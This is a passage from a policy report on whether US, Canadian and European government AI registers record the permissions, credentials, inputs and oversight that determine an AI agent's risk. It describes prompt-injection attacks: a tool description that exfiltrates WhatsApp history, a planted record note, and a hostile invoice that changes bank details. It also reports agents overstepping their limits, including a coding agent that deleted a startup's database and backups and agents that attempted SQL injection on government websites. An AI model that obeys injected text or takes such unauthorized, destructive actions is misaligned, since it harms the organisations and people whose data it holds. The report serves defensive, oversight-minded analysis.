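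A good score also depends on the attacker. The older attacker succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 5, which looked much safer than Fable 5.1 in that test. Opus 5 looked much worse when a stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts. Anthropic considers the second test a stress test because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios.

New attacks can worsen a model's score even if the model stays the same. Gray Swan compiles successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. When Opus 5 was new, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time. By September, after Gray Swan had added new attacks, Anthropic put the figure at 4.8 percent. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 percent.

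OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5 percent for Astra on a slightly different version of the benchmark, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent. The attacker in that test was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to send an attack, observe the response and try again. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the result may partly reflect training against the same attacker.

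The kind of work an agent does can matter as much as the choice of model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

### Why a small rate still matters

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

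P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.5 percent, the best result in the second competition, and n = 200, this gives about 63 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Here n is the number of attacks the agent reads, not the number of emails. If one email in a hundred contained an attack, an agent would read about 200 attacks in 20,000 emails. A busy public office could receive 20,000 emails in a few weeks, while a small one might take years.

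Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overstates how often attackers succeed at least once. At 17.8 percent per attempt, it predicts that attackers would break Opus 4.6 within ten attempts about 86 percent of the time, but they succeeded only 78.6 percent of the time within 200. Opus 5's rate of 2.68 percent implies at least one success in nearly all 40 coding scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 27.

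The formula overestimates the risk here because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. All five successful attacks on Opus 5 in the computer-use test (with extended reasoning on) were in the same scenario. A government's agent is more like one scenario than the average of 40, so its attack success rate may be far higher or lower than the published one.

The errors can also be correlated across agents. If 50 agencies buy the same product and set it up the same way, an email that fools one agent may fool most of the others. Adding up 50 separate risks would then be misleading, because there might be no incidents for a year and then 50 in a day.

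### From test scenarios to government offices

Test attackers have advantages that real ones usually lack. In the second competition, they could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Someone attacking a permit office would have to guess which tools its agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks with a single exchange. However, real attackers can read the reply to their first email and then send a second, and the competition did not allow such follow-ups.

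The tests also can't measure how much damage an attack would do in a particular office, because that depends on the agent's permissions there. The researchers invented the permissions in their tests, so the results apply to the model and the scenario, but not to an account that a real administrator set up.

Success rates also don't measure how often attacks occur. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found detections of hidden instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1 percent of the prompts it observed. These detections can include false alarms and researchers' tests, and Check Point's customers may not resemble government offices.

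In a more realistic test, Gray Swan is offering prizes for attacks on agents inside the products that companies release, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. This should show how well those products' safeguards work, but not how an agency has configured them.

### Harm without an attacker

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on a Claude Opus model. During a routine task, it found an access key in the company's code. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent used this key to reach the database and delete it along with the backups.

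Nobody tricked this agent, and the key was genuine. An inventory entry based on the tools the company had deliberately connected might not have mentioned the database. An accurate entry would have had to cover every credential the agent could reach, including any that employees had left unsecured.

The PocketOS case is not unique. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells tools for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to report a high number. But developers also see this behaviour in tests. According to NeuralTrust, another security company, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials.

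In September 2026, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had targeted websites of the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Education Department during testing, according to Moon's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026). The agents accessed data from the SEC and the Census Bureau and tried to hack an Education Department site, according to DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026).

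In *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*, Kovacs (2026) reported that AI agents tried SQL injection, which means sending a website text that its database may run as a command. Library and Archives Canada was among the targets. The agents seem to have been looking for public data, and researchers linked some of them to OpenAI.

The agencies did not operate these agents, so even a complete inventory of government AI would have omitted them. But a government's own research agent could do the same to somebody else's website if it had open internet access and no limits on what it could send.

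### Eight facts an entry would need

This evidence points to eight facts that decide an agent's risk, whether or not current forms include them. The table shows what these facts might be for the permit office's agent.

| Fact | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Tools and permitted actions | Searches permit records, updates addresses and answers email |
| Read or write | Can change addresses but only read payment records |
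| Credential: whose, its scope and its lifetime | The agent's own account, which opens only the sender's file and expires after an hour |
| Untrusted sources it reads | Emails and attachments from the public |
| Outward channels | Email, only to the address on the resident's file |
| Actions that need human approval | Refunds and changes of address |
| Logging and shutdown | The city keeps a log of every action for a year, and the duty manager can disable the account |
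| Model version and last change of configuration | The exact model, any substitute model and the date of the latest change |

**Tools and permitted actions.** An agent's tools determine what an injected instruction can achieve, and may also affect how often it works. In the second competition, 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded against agents with specialised tools, such as those for health care or finance, compared with 2.5 percent against coding agents. The rate may have been lower for coding agents because their scenarios were more like the models' safety training.

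**Read or write access.** With read-only access, the PocketOS agent could not have deleted a database. But read-only access can still cause harm. The security company Reco tested an agent for customer records on the Salesforce Agentforce platform. Reco planted a fake internal note in one record, and the agent followed its instruction to search for another company's deals. The search changed nothing, but it retrieved business information that the user had not asked for.

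**Credential.** One agent in the 2025 competition was a medical clerk with a tool that could open 100 patients' records. Only a sentence in its instructions told it not to look up anyone except the current patient, and participants had to persuade it to break that rule. If its account had opened only that patient's record, the agent could not have leaked the others, whatever it read. The Reco agent also had explicit instructions to treat text in records as data. An inventory entry should therefore distinguish between what an agent has been told not to do and what its account prevents.

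There is less evidence about how a key's lifetime affects risk, because none of these tests compared long-lived keys with short-lived ones. But a key that expires after an hour is much less likely to work when an agent finds it months later. It also matters whose account the agent uses. If it uses an employee's account, it may get all of that employee's permissions, and the log may not show whether the agent or the employee made a change.

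**Untrusted sources.** The best evidence for including an agent's untrusted sources in an inventory is the gap between direct and hidden attacks in the tests of GPT-5.6 and in the 2025 competition. Reco's test suggests that the entry should cover internal databases as well as email and websites, because outsiders may have written some of the text in those databases. An answer of "internal records only" therefore does not always mean that the agent is safe.

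An agent can leak data only if it has a way to send it out. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs connected an assistant to WhatsApp and to a malicious tool disguised as a source of random facts. The tool's description contained instructions to send the user's message history to an attacker's phone number, according to SmarterArticles. The assistant sent the data through WhatsApp, which the user had approved. Limiting which numbers the assistant could message would have stopped this version of the attack, but it would not stop an attacker who wanted to destroy data.

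**Human approval.** OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 percent of cases. A policy that told the model when to ask the user before acting reduced that rate to 8.0 percent, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the policy made little difference overall (3.4 against 3.0 percent) and almost none for data leaks.

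That policy was an instruction to the models, which did not always follow it. Software that blocks a payment until an employee approves it would be more reliable, so an entry should state who or what enforces the approval. It should also state what each approval covers. The WhatsApp attack bypassed the user's approval because the assistant misused a tool the user had already accepted.

**Logging and shutdown.** An employee can't rely on an agent's own report of what it did, as the missed-deadline scenario shows. The log of its actions may be the only evidence, although Dziemian and colleagues warn that logs are often too long and complex for people to check effectively. A shutdown procedure helps if an agent misbehaves for hours, but nobody at PocketOS could have reacted within nine seconds. Limits on the agent's account matter more than a shutdown procedure when actions are fast and irreversible.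 OpenAI uses both kinds of protection for its most capable models by isolating them and having an automated monitor alert staff who can stop their work.

**Model version and last change.** An inventory entry that named only Claude Fable 5.1 would have been wrong for most requests in Anthropic's coding tests, because an older, weaker model answered them. A product name is even less informative, since the supplier can replace the model behind it.

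The date of the last change matters because an agent can become dangerous after someone approves it. The random-facts tool in Invariant Labs' demonstration was harmless when the user installed it, but its description changed later. Attackers have since begun planting malicious configuration files that agents reload in later sessions, according to SmarterArticles. A yearly inventory update could miss such a change for months.

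## Comparing the forms field by field

None of the four forms compared below has a question about the account an agent works through. The forms cover the other seven facts from the attack tests only a little better, because an official can sometimes include them in the answer to an open question about something else.

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) lists 47 questions for the federal inventory, and the 2025 version lists 32. The Dutch national standard is the form behind the Algorithm Register. The Eurocities standard is a shared form involving nine European cities. The columns for these two European forms follow the description by Peljto and colleagues, so "absent" there means they describe no such field. "Free text" means the fact would be a natural answer to an open question. "Partly" means a question relates to the fact but doesn't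 fully establish it.

| Fact | US 2024 | US 2025 | Dutch standard | Eurocities standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permitted actions | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Read or write access | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Credential | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Untrusted sources | Absent | Absent | Free text | Partly |
| Outward channels | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
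| Human approval | Partly, for some uses | Free text | Free text | Partly |
| Logging and shutdown | Partly, for some uses | Partly, for some uses | Free text | Partly |
| Model version and last change | Absent | Absent | Free text, for the model only | Absent |

The empty credential row is the most serious gap, because an account's permissions still limit the damage after a model has followed an attacker's instructions. The "free text" cells may also look more useful than they are, because their content depends on what each official thinks to mention.

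### What the city and European forms ask

The Dutch standard has four sections: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Officials use a free-text field to describe how the system works and must state there whether it is self-learning. They could also list an agent's tools or name its model, but nothing prompts them to.

Peljto and colleagues criticise the Dutch data field because it does not separate the data used to train a system from the data the system reads in use. This vagueness helps slightly with agents, because an official can list data the agent reads, such as "emails from the public". The federal form asks only about data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model.

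The Eurocities standard is the best of the four on this point because it requires a separate answer about the data a system reads in operation. However, it does not require an answer about who can write to those sources. "Customer records" would be a complete answer even if outsiders had written some of the notes in those records, as in Reco's test attack.

Cities using the Eurocities standard must also document how they monitor performance, how people can intervene and how residents can object. Another field records the type of use as descriptive, diagnostic, predictive or prescriptive. A prescriptive system recommends actions, but the standard has no category for systems that also carry them out. Participation is voluntary, so a city that leaves a required field empty faces no penalty.

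Neither standard has a place to attach a model card, a document in which a developer summarises what a model is for and how it performed in tests. A card would identify the model but would not show an agent's permissions. The German register proposed in 2025 would keep a time-stamped version of every entry, so readers could see when an official had edited one. They would still miss any new tool that an administrator connected without telling the official.

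New York City's form comes closest to recording whether a human must approve an agent's actions. Its autonomy question separates tools that wait for an employee's permission from tools that act unless an employee overrides them. But one agent can have different rules for different actions. The permit office's agent might send email on its own but need approval to issue refunds, so neither label would describe it accurately.

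### Near misses on the federal form

Agents clearly belong in the federal inventory. The legal definition of AI, from the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, includes "an intelligent software agent" that pursues goals by planning and acting. OMB's 2024 guidance excludes software that follows only rules written by people. For prompt injection, that exclusion is sensible, because a fixed script will not take new instructions from an email.

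The 2025 form has a multiple-choice field called "AI Classification". GSA, which handles much of the government's purchasing, chose classical or predictive machine learning for a tool that assesses risks from suppliers. An answer such as "agentic AI" would help a reader find the agents. But the form has no follow-up questions for any classification, so the reader would know that the software can act, but not what it can act on.

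The outputs field could provide more information. It is available for every use, and an official could write that an agent "updates addresses and emails a confirmation to the resident", which would show that the agent uses a tool, has write access and can communicate externally. But officials only have to describe the AI system's outputs, and "text" is a valid answer, as the FBI entry shows.

For security, agencies report whether the use has an authorization to operate and, if so, the name of the approved system. An auditor can use the name to request the right security file, but a member of the public learns only that the system was approved. The form has a field for a link to the privacy impact assessment, if one is public, but no similar field for a security document.

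Two other questions help in some cases. Agencies must state whether a use involves personal information they maintain, which gives some idea of what an agent might leak. They must also link to the source code if it is open. A programmer could often tell from the code which tools an agent has, though the permissions on its account are normally set elsewhere.

An honest official at a licensing office could submit identical entries for two agents that answer applicants' emails, even though the second is far more dangerous than the first. The first drafts replies for an employee to send and can open only the sender's file. The second sends its replies itself and can open every file in the database. Both entries would list the same problem (slow replies), benefit (faster replies), vendor, approved system and use of personal information. If the official describes the output as "replies to applicants'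 questions", the remaining fields would match too.

### What the high-impact label means for agents

The nine extra questions for deployed high-impact uses are more relevant to the risks of AI agents. One is whether the agency has a process for monitoring adverse effects on the AI's performance and security, and on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Another is whether the use has an "appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm".

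The monitoring and fail-safe fields are both multiple choice, so a "yes" can mean many things. An agency that checks a sample of an agent's replies every month but keeps no log of its actions could reasonably report a monitoring process. Its fail-safe might be a block on deletions, an approval step or an emergency switch.

The question about potential impacts allows more detail because it is free text. It is the most natural place on the form for an official to explain what would happen if the agent obeyed a hostile instruction, but pilots are exempt from answering it, even if the agent already reads real email through a real account.

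Officials applying the "principal basis" test will naturally consider an agent's purpose. The second licensing agent answers questions, and employees decide who gets a licence, so "not high-impact" is a defensible label. If an attacker got the agent to send out other applicants' files, the harm would come from the agent's access to those files, which the test does not measure.

The label can still cover some agents that make no decisions about individuals. An agent that adjusted the gates of a dam would very likely qualify, because the definition includes effects on critical infrastructure. An official in a hurry is unlikely to read the definition as covering an agent that might email a confidential file. An agency could argue that sending the file is an action with significant effects, but it would be odd to call the agent's output "a principal basis" for an action that nobody wanted it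 to take.

Recent advice on hiring shows how the gap could arise. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, issued a memo about AI in federal recruitment. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the agency said AI that helps evaluate applicants, or helps with quality control before a job offer, probably falls outside the category that requires more risk management.

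That may be reasonable if the AI only helps an employee compare applications. But strangers write résumés and can hide instructions in them. An agent that read résumés and could also send email or open other applicants' files would be considerably exposed to prompt injection. If the agency followed the memo and classified the agent as not high-impact, it could skip the questions about monitoring and fail-safes.

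Agencies may also misapply the label. The Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). If an agency fails to label a high-impact use as such, all nine questions that depend on the label are skipped.

### The autonomy question OMB dropped

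On the 2024 federal form, OMB asked agencies whether the AI in each use they had labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting could carry out a decision or action "without direct human involvement" that could significantly affect rights or safety. FedScoop reported in mid-2025 that the new instructions no longer included this question.

The old question had some of the same weaknesses as the new form. It applied only to uses that already had one of the two labels, so the licensing agents would probably have escaped it. It also allowed only one answer, with no space to name the actions. Still, a reader could have used it to separate tools that advise an employee from tools that act, and the 2025 form has no field that allows this.

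OMB made other changes at the same time, and several of them are improvements for anyone interested in agents:

| Subject | 2024 form | 2025 form |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without a person | Asked of rights- or safety-impacting uses | Not asked |
| Opting out in favour of a person | Asked of rights- or safety-impacting uses | Not asked |
| Fail-safe | Not asked | Asked of deployed high-impact uses |
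| Monitoring | Covers performance and effects on rights or safety | Also covers security and privacy |
| Training for operators | Not asked | Asked of deployed high-impact uses |
| Security approval | Whether the use has one | Also the name of the approved system |

The 2025 form is therefore somewhat better on security and worse on autonomy. OMB could have kept the old question, which takes one click to answer. OMB may have dropped the question to shorten the form, since the new one has 15 fewer questions and also omits topics such as how long staff waited for developer tools.

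The missing answer has become more important since then. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). One official's remark does not show how many federal systems run without supervision, but it suggests that readers should not assume an employee approves what an agent does. The inventory no longer gives them a direct way to check.

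OMB does not appear to have published new instructions for 2026. GSA's page about its own use of AI, last updated on October 16, 2026, still linked to the 2025 inventory. That is weak evidence, because inventories appear late in the cycle. The 2025 inventories were due on January 28, 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown delayed the original December deadline (FedScoop, 2026).

OMB may also have circulated new instructions without publishing them, and these could include questions about agents. It circulated the 2025 instructions inside the government in June of that year, and outsiders learned of them only because FedScoop obtained a copy.

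### Registers in other countries

Das and Guha provide the widest check on whether the gaps in these forms are peculiar to a few governments. They searched for national AI registers in June and July 2026 and found 17. Three, in Australia, China and India, had no comparable public dataset, so the researchers analysed the other 14 together with two international collections. They excluded registers run by single cities.

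Different registers use different words for the same thing, so the researchers grouped the questions into 23 concepts and recorded which concepts each register covered. They scored the similarity of each pair of registers by dividing the number of concepts covered by both by the number covered by at least one. If two registers cover ten concepts each and share six, they cover 14 between them, and the score is 6/14, or 0.43.

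The average score was 0.53, so a typical pair shared about half of the concepts that either had. Chile and Colombia were the most alike, at 0.85. Registers that opened within two years of each other scored only slightly higher than the rest (0.540 against 0.504), and the difference could be due to chance. Governments do not seem to be converging on a standard form, so a good set of questions about agents in one country would not automatically spread to others.

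All 16 registers gave each system's name and the organisation responsible, and most included a description, the type of technology and the stage of development. Only the Dutch and US registers covered risks, and only the US register covered appeals. The researchers worked from published data, so they may have missed questions whose answers appear only in attached documents.

None of the 23 concepts is about security, even though the US form asks about security approval. The researchers must have left that question out or merged it into a broader concept. They excluded questions specific to one source, so the absence of a security concept suggests that few registers have security questions in common.

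The nearest concept to autonomy is "human involvement", which combines questions about whether a person must review the result, can intervene, or takes part in the final decision. Combining them is sensible when comparing 16 registers, but the differences are crucial for an agent. An employee who must approve a payment can prevent a fraudulent one, while an employee who can only intervene may not find out until after the money has been sent.

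The US register was the broadest in the study, covering 21 of the 23 concepts, but even it has no question about an agent's credentials. It was also the least complete, with an average of 54.9 percent of eligible answers filled in. Argentina and Singapore reached 100 percent, but their registers covered only five and eight concepts. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, compulsory for central government departments since 2024, has almost no blanks in its 133 records. These completion rates don't measure whether the questions were the right ones.

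### Canada's register

Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. The register's fields include a system's description, capabilities, data sources, users, developer and results, and whether it uses the government's banks of personal information.

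The researchers sorted the information in the entries into three topics: how the AI supports decisions, how it fits into the organisation's procedures, and how much judgment it leaves to employees. The register had useful information on the first topic but much less on the other two. Entries rarely included how employees learn to use a system, recognise its failures or combine its results with their own judgment. Many described tasks such as classifying or summarising documents without mentioning that the AI could get them wrong.

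One person did the initial coding and discussed it with three colleagues. They did not measure how often two readers would have agreed, so another team might have classified some entries differently. The study also covers only what departments wrote. A department may train its staff well without mentioning it, especially if the form has no question about training.

Some entries list connections to ticketing software, old databases or document stores, which a security specialist would want to know about. The entries often omit who checks the work as it passes between systems. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

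About 86 percent of the listed systems are for government employees. For residents, an internal agent can be more worrying than a public-facing one, because it is more likely to have access to case files and staff email. It may also process text written by outsiders, since employees ask such tools to summarise the documents they receive.

Canada's register also has a rough equivalent of the American security question. Many of the internal tools it lists are certified for "Protected B" information, which is of medium sensitivity. Like an authorization to operate, this certification shows that a system is allowed to handle sensitive files, but not whether it can send them to anyone.

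### The case that these forms are for rights, not security

A designer of these registers could fairly object that they were never meant for security specialists. According to Peljto and colleagues, the Dutch standard's stated aim is to protect people, their fundamental rights and public values, and to let citizens question the government. The designer could add that security staff have their own files, and that serving them too would make a register longer and harder to read.

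The objection is strong for some of the eight facts. A resident has little use for knowing how long an access key lasts or how many months a city keeps its logs. The objection is much weaker for facts about whether an agent can change a resident's file, send it to someone else or refuse an application before any employee has looked at it. A person whose benefits stop because an agent followed a stranger's instructions has lost something that a rights-based register is supposed to protect. Members of the Dutch citizens' panel, who did not have hackers in mind, asked whether an official could change an algorithm's result.

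The federal form focuses on rights, but it also already has questions about security approval, security monitoring and source code. Even with that focus, the government's treatment of privacy is incomplete. GAO (2026) found that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

Secrecy is a better reason for caution, because a public list of which agents can open which databases would be useful to an attacker. The Canadian researchers accept that a security tool's entry may be vague on purpose. But a form can include fields that are left out of the public version, as OMB's already does. The German proposal divides its 30 fields into public and internal, and the European Union's planned database of high-risk AI will have a non-public section for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

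Answering eight more questions would also take officials' time. Agencies already leave many federal fields blank, and asking the questions about every use would probably produce more blanks. Most listed systems are not agents, however, and would not need them. Das and Guha suggest a short common core for every entry, with extra modules on subjects such as risk and human involvement. A module for agents could work like the high-impact questions, but apply when the AI can act in another system. An official could usually find that out by asking whoever set up the AI's account.

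## Published entries for agents, and agents that need no entry

Extra questions about agents would help only if agencies could tell which of their systems are agents. Of the fields on the federal form, AI classification comes closest to identifying them. GSA chose "Agentic AI" in that field for one of the 49 entries on its 2025 list.

### The purchasing agency's one agent

The entry is for FAS Vision Agentforce, a customer-service system for the Federal Acquisition Service, the part of GSA that buys goods and services for other agencies. GSA is still developing or acquiring it. The system is meant to handle routine inquiries, such as questions about an order's status, and to open a case when a customer reports a delivery problem. This is almost the same job the online shop's agent had with the lost parcel.

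GSA's web page shows five fields for each use: its name, the problem it is meant to solve, its topic, its classification and its stage of development. A reader can work out some of the eight facts from these.

| Fact | What the entry shows | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permitted actions | It handles order inquiries and opens cases | Whether it can also cancel or change an order |
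| Read or write access | It can probably create case records | Which other records it can change |
| Credential | Nothing | Whose account it uses and how many customers' orders that account opens |
| Untrusted sources | Customers' inquiries | Whether people outside government can send it messages |
| Outward channels | It presumably replies to customers | Whether it can write to any address |
| Human approval | It should reduce the work of customer-service staff | Which actions an employee must approve |
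| Logging and shutdown | Nothing | Whether GSA keeps a log and who can stop the agent |
| Model version and last change | Only the product's name | Which model it runs on and when anyone last changed it |

This entry is fairly good by the standards of the form. The official who wrote it described what the system would do, although the field requires only the problem it should solve. GSA may not yet have made some of the decisions missing from the entry, and it can't describe an account that doesn't exist. But the form will still have no field for the account once GSA creates it.

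The name suggests that GSA is using Salesforce's Agentforce, the platform on which Reco got a test agent to search for another company's deals. GSA may configure its own agent much more tightly, but nobody could confirm that from the entry.

### Agents under other labels

GSA classified 19 of its other entries as generative AI, 18 as natural language processing, six as machine learning, four as computer vision, and the remaining one as "Other". Some of these systems may also be able to take actions.

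Gemini for Google Workspace is the most important example because it is already deployed, while GSA's only labelled agent is not yet running. GSA labelled Gemini generative AI, and the entry lists its uses as drafting documents, analysing data, improving communication and "workflow automation". An automated workflow could be a rule that saves attachments to a folder or an agent that reads and answers incoming email, so the product may contain agents despite its label.

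GSA's RPA Cloud Connection entry has the label "Computer Vision". RPA stands for robotic process automation, software that repeats an employee's routine steps in other programs. GSA plans to connect its RPA test environment to a cloud AI service that will extract data from invoices, receipts, forms and emails. Outside companies write many of those documents, so if a language model does the extraction, a supplier could hide instructions in an invoice. The damage would depend on what the RPA software does with the extracted data. A wrong number in a spreadsheet is much less serious than one in a payment form.

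Product names aren't a reliable guide either. GSA's ServiceNow Virtual Agent helps employees research computer problems and find IT procedures, which a chatbot could do without changing anything. Another planned ServiceNow tool, labelled machine learning, does make changes, because it automatically sends each help-desk ticket to the right group. But it isn't very dangerous if it can only choose the group.

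Shared platforms are harder to describe in one entry. GSA's USAi.gov offers other agencies a chatbot and access to a set of models through a programming interface. Those agencies could use it to build their own agents, which they would be responsible for reporting. GSA also has an entry called "Tier 1 Use Cases", listed as deployed, which covers an unspecified number of experiments and low-stakes tasks with non-sensitive information.

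On December 1, 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched an "agentic AI" platform for all its employees, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Staff can use agents to manage regulatory meeting schedules, help review products before they go on sale, or automate parts of inspections. The agency stressed that the platform has built-in human oversight and that using it is optional.

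A scheduling agent needs access to a calendar, while an agent that helps with product reviews may need a company's confidential data. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario, so the FDA could list these agents separately. If the agency listed the platform only once, the entry could not describe each agent's permissions, even with better questions on the form.

### How many entries have the agentic label?

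Nobody seems to have published a government-wide count of agentic entries, although the classification field should make one easy. AI Analytics breaks the 3,611 entries down by agency, topic and stage, but not by type of AI. The best evidence on the trend is from FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, which found "multiple" agentic uses at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2025. These were a small part of the department's list, but a year earlier only a handful of entries across the government were called AI agents.

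Together, FedScoop's article and GSA's list identify four:

| Agency | Use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Customer inquiries about orders | Pre-deployment |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (HHS) | Research reports, using OpenAI's Deep Research | Pilot |
| Health Resources and Services Administration (HHS) | Responses to freedom-of-information requests | Pre-deployment |
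| National Institutes of Health (HHS) | Staff questions about ethics policies | Pre-deployment |

None of the four was fully deployed, but they are only examples, so the government may have had other agents in full use. The examples show how widely systems called agents can vary. The ethics agent may do little more than a chatbot. The agent for information requests could be far riskier if no employee reviews its responses, because anyone can write a request and the records it searches may include some that the agency must not release.

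Unusually, the entry for the Deep Research pilot includes a test result. An internal study found that 94 percent of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports, most of them within 30 minutes. That is useful evidence of the tool's quality, but not of how it would respond to a document containing hostile instructions.

Jennifer Rostami, a GSA official who works on technology talent, said in June 2026 that the public inventories reflect tasks such as summarising emails, and that "how agencies are experimenting with AI" gets no public discussion (MeriTalk, 2026). GSA's own inventory is a partial counterexample, since 29 of its 49 entries are for uses in pre-deployment. But experiments can be exempt as research, and staff can try out an agent long before anyone writes an entry.

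City registers are even harder to search for agents. Neither the Dutch form nor Helsinki's entry headings include a category for agents, and New York's "fully autonomous" category is too broad to identify them. Bagchi's study, the New York audits and the press coverage of these registers do not mention a municipal entry for an agent.

In Canada, the Government of Ontario's *AI use cases in the OPS* (2025) has a yes-or-no field for whether a use is autonomous and a text field for the decision-making tasks the AI performs and where human oversight occurs. This format suits agents better than a single label because an official can explain, for example, that the AI sends reminders by itself but needs approval to close a file. But the whole file is 2.1 kilobytes, or roughly 350 words, so it can hold only a handful of entries.

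### Two agents with the same entry

Even a correct label leaves out most of what matters. Suppose a federal agency has an agent that deals with questions about suppliers' invoices, and an official fills in the form as follows:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Use case name | Invoice Query Assistant |
| Stage of development | Deployed |
| High-impact | No |
| AI classification | Agentic AI |
| Problem | Staff take too long to resolve queries about invoices |
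| Expected benefits | Faster answers and fewer late payments |
| Outputs | Resolved invoice queries |
| Source | Purchased from a vendor |
| Authorization to operate | Yes, under the agency's finance system |
| Data for training or evaluation | 500 past invoice queries |
| Personal information | Yes |

In the first version of this agent, an employee types a question, such as why a supplier's invoice is still unpaid. The agent searches the invoices, the contract and the payment records, and tells her that the purchase order number is wrong. It uses the employee's login, which gives access to the files of the 40 suppliers she handles, but it has permission only to read them. The employee corrects the number herself.

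The second version monitors a mailbox where suppliers send questions. It uses the finance office's shared account, which can open and change the records of all 3,000 suppliers. When a supplier points out a wrong purchase order number, the agent corrects it and replies. The official can truthfully use the same entry, because both agents resolve invoice queries.

Suppose an attacker, posing as a supplier, emails an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace another supplier's bank details with their own. The second agent could make the change, and the agency's next payment to that supplier would go to the attacker. The log might show only that a person or program using the finance office's account had edited the record.

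The first agent might still read the invoice if an employee saved it in the supplier's file. It might then give her a false answer and persuade her to change the bank details. But it couldn't change them itself or open the files of the other 2,960 suppliers.

As with the licensing agents, the official can defend the "no" for high-impact in both cases. If the agency switched from the first version to the second, the official could review the entry at the next yearly update and find nothing to correct.

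### Agents that need no entry

Consolidated reporting may leave even less than this on the public record about many agents. It covers twenty categories of commercial AI, including generating code, prioritising incoming email, booking travel, searching for agency information, managing help-desk tickets and managing security controls.

OMB's reason is that AI has become so common in commercial software that requiring a separate report on every instance would be "impracticable." The law does not let agencies omit these uses altogether, so they must certify each year that the uses exist and publish the list. If many offices have the same use, the agency can report it once.

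The resulting form has only five columns. Two list the category and examples of commercial products, and in the other three the agency reports whether it has such a use, which product it chose and roughly how many licences or users there are. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) is the version completed by the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that settles disputes over workplace-safety penalties. The commission answered yes in five of the twenty categories and reported 1 to 100 licences or users for each.

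For some agencies, this short form is the whole inventory. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the agency reviewed its AI and found nothing that needed an individual entry. It lists commercial products in eleven categories, nine of which involve Microsoft 365 Copilot. Every answer about the number of licences or users was again 1 to 100.

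Agents can enter the inventory this way because the categories are based on a product's purpose, which an agent can share with a much simpler tool. "Generating code using AI" clearly covers a program that suggests the next line for a programmer to accept. An agency might also choose it for a coding agent that runs commands, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. The form's examples include Tableau Agent, which makes charts, so at least one product sold as an agent was expected to fit.

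Other categories involve access that matters for security. Software that sorts incoming email has to read messages from strangers. A travel tool may be able to spend the agency's money, and an AI that implements security controls may be able to block an employee's account. The form has no question about whether the product takes these actions itself or only suggests them.

OMB's guidance can sensibly be read to cover these cases, but applying it that way depends on an official noticing what the product can do. OMB requires agencies to list AI embedded in other software unless an exception applies, and tells them to include a use when they are unsure. On a strict reading, a coding agent that can delete a database needs its own entry because it does more than generate code. But an official who finds "generating code" on the list of common uses has little reason to investigate further.

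Agencies must also write a separate entry for any high-impact use of a commercial tool. This requirement should cover a tool that helps decide who gets a benefit, but probably not the second invoice agent.

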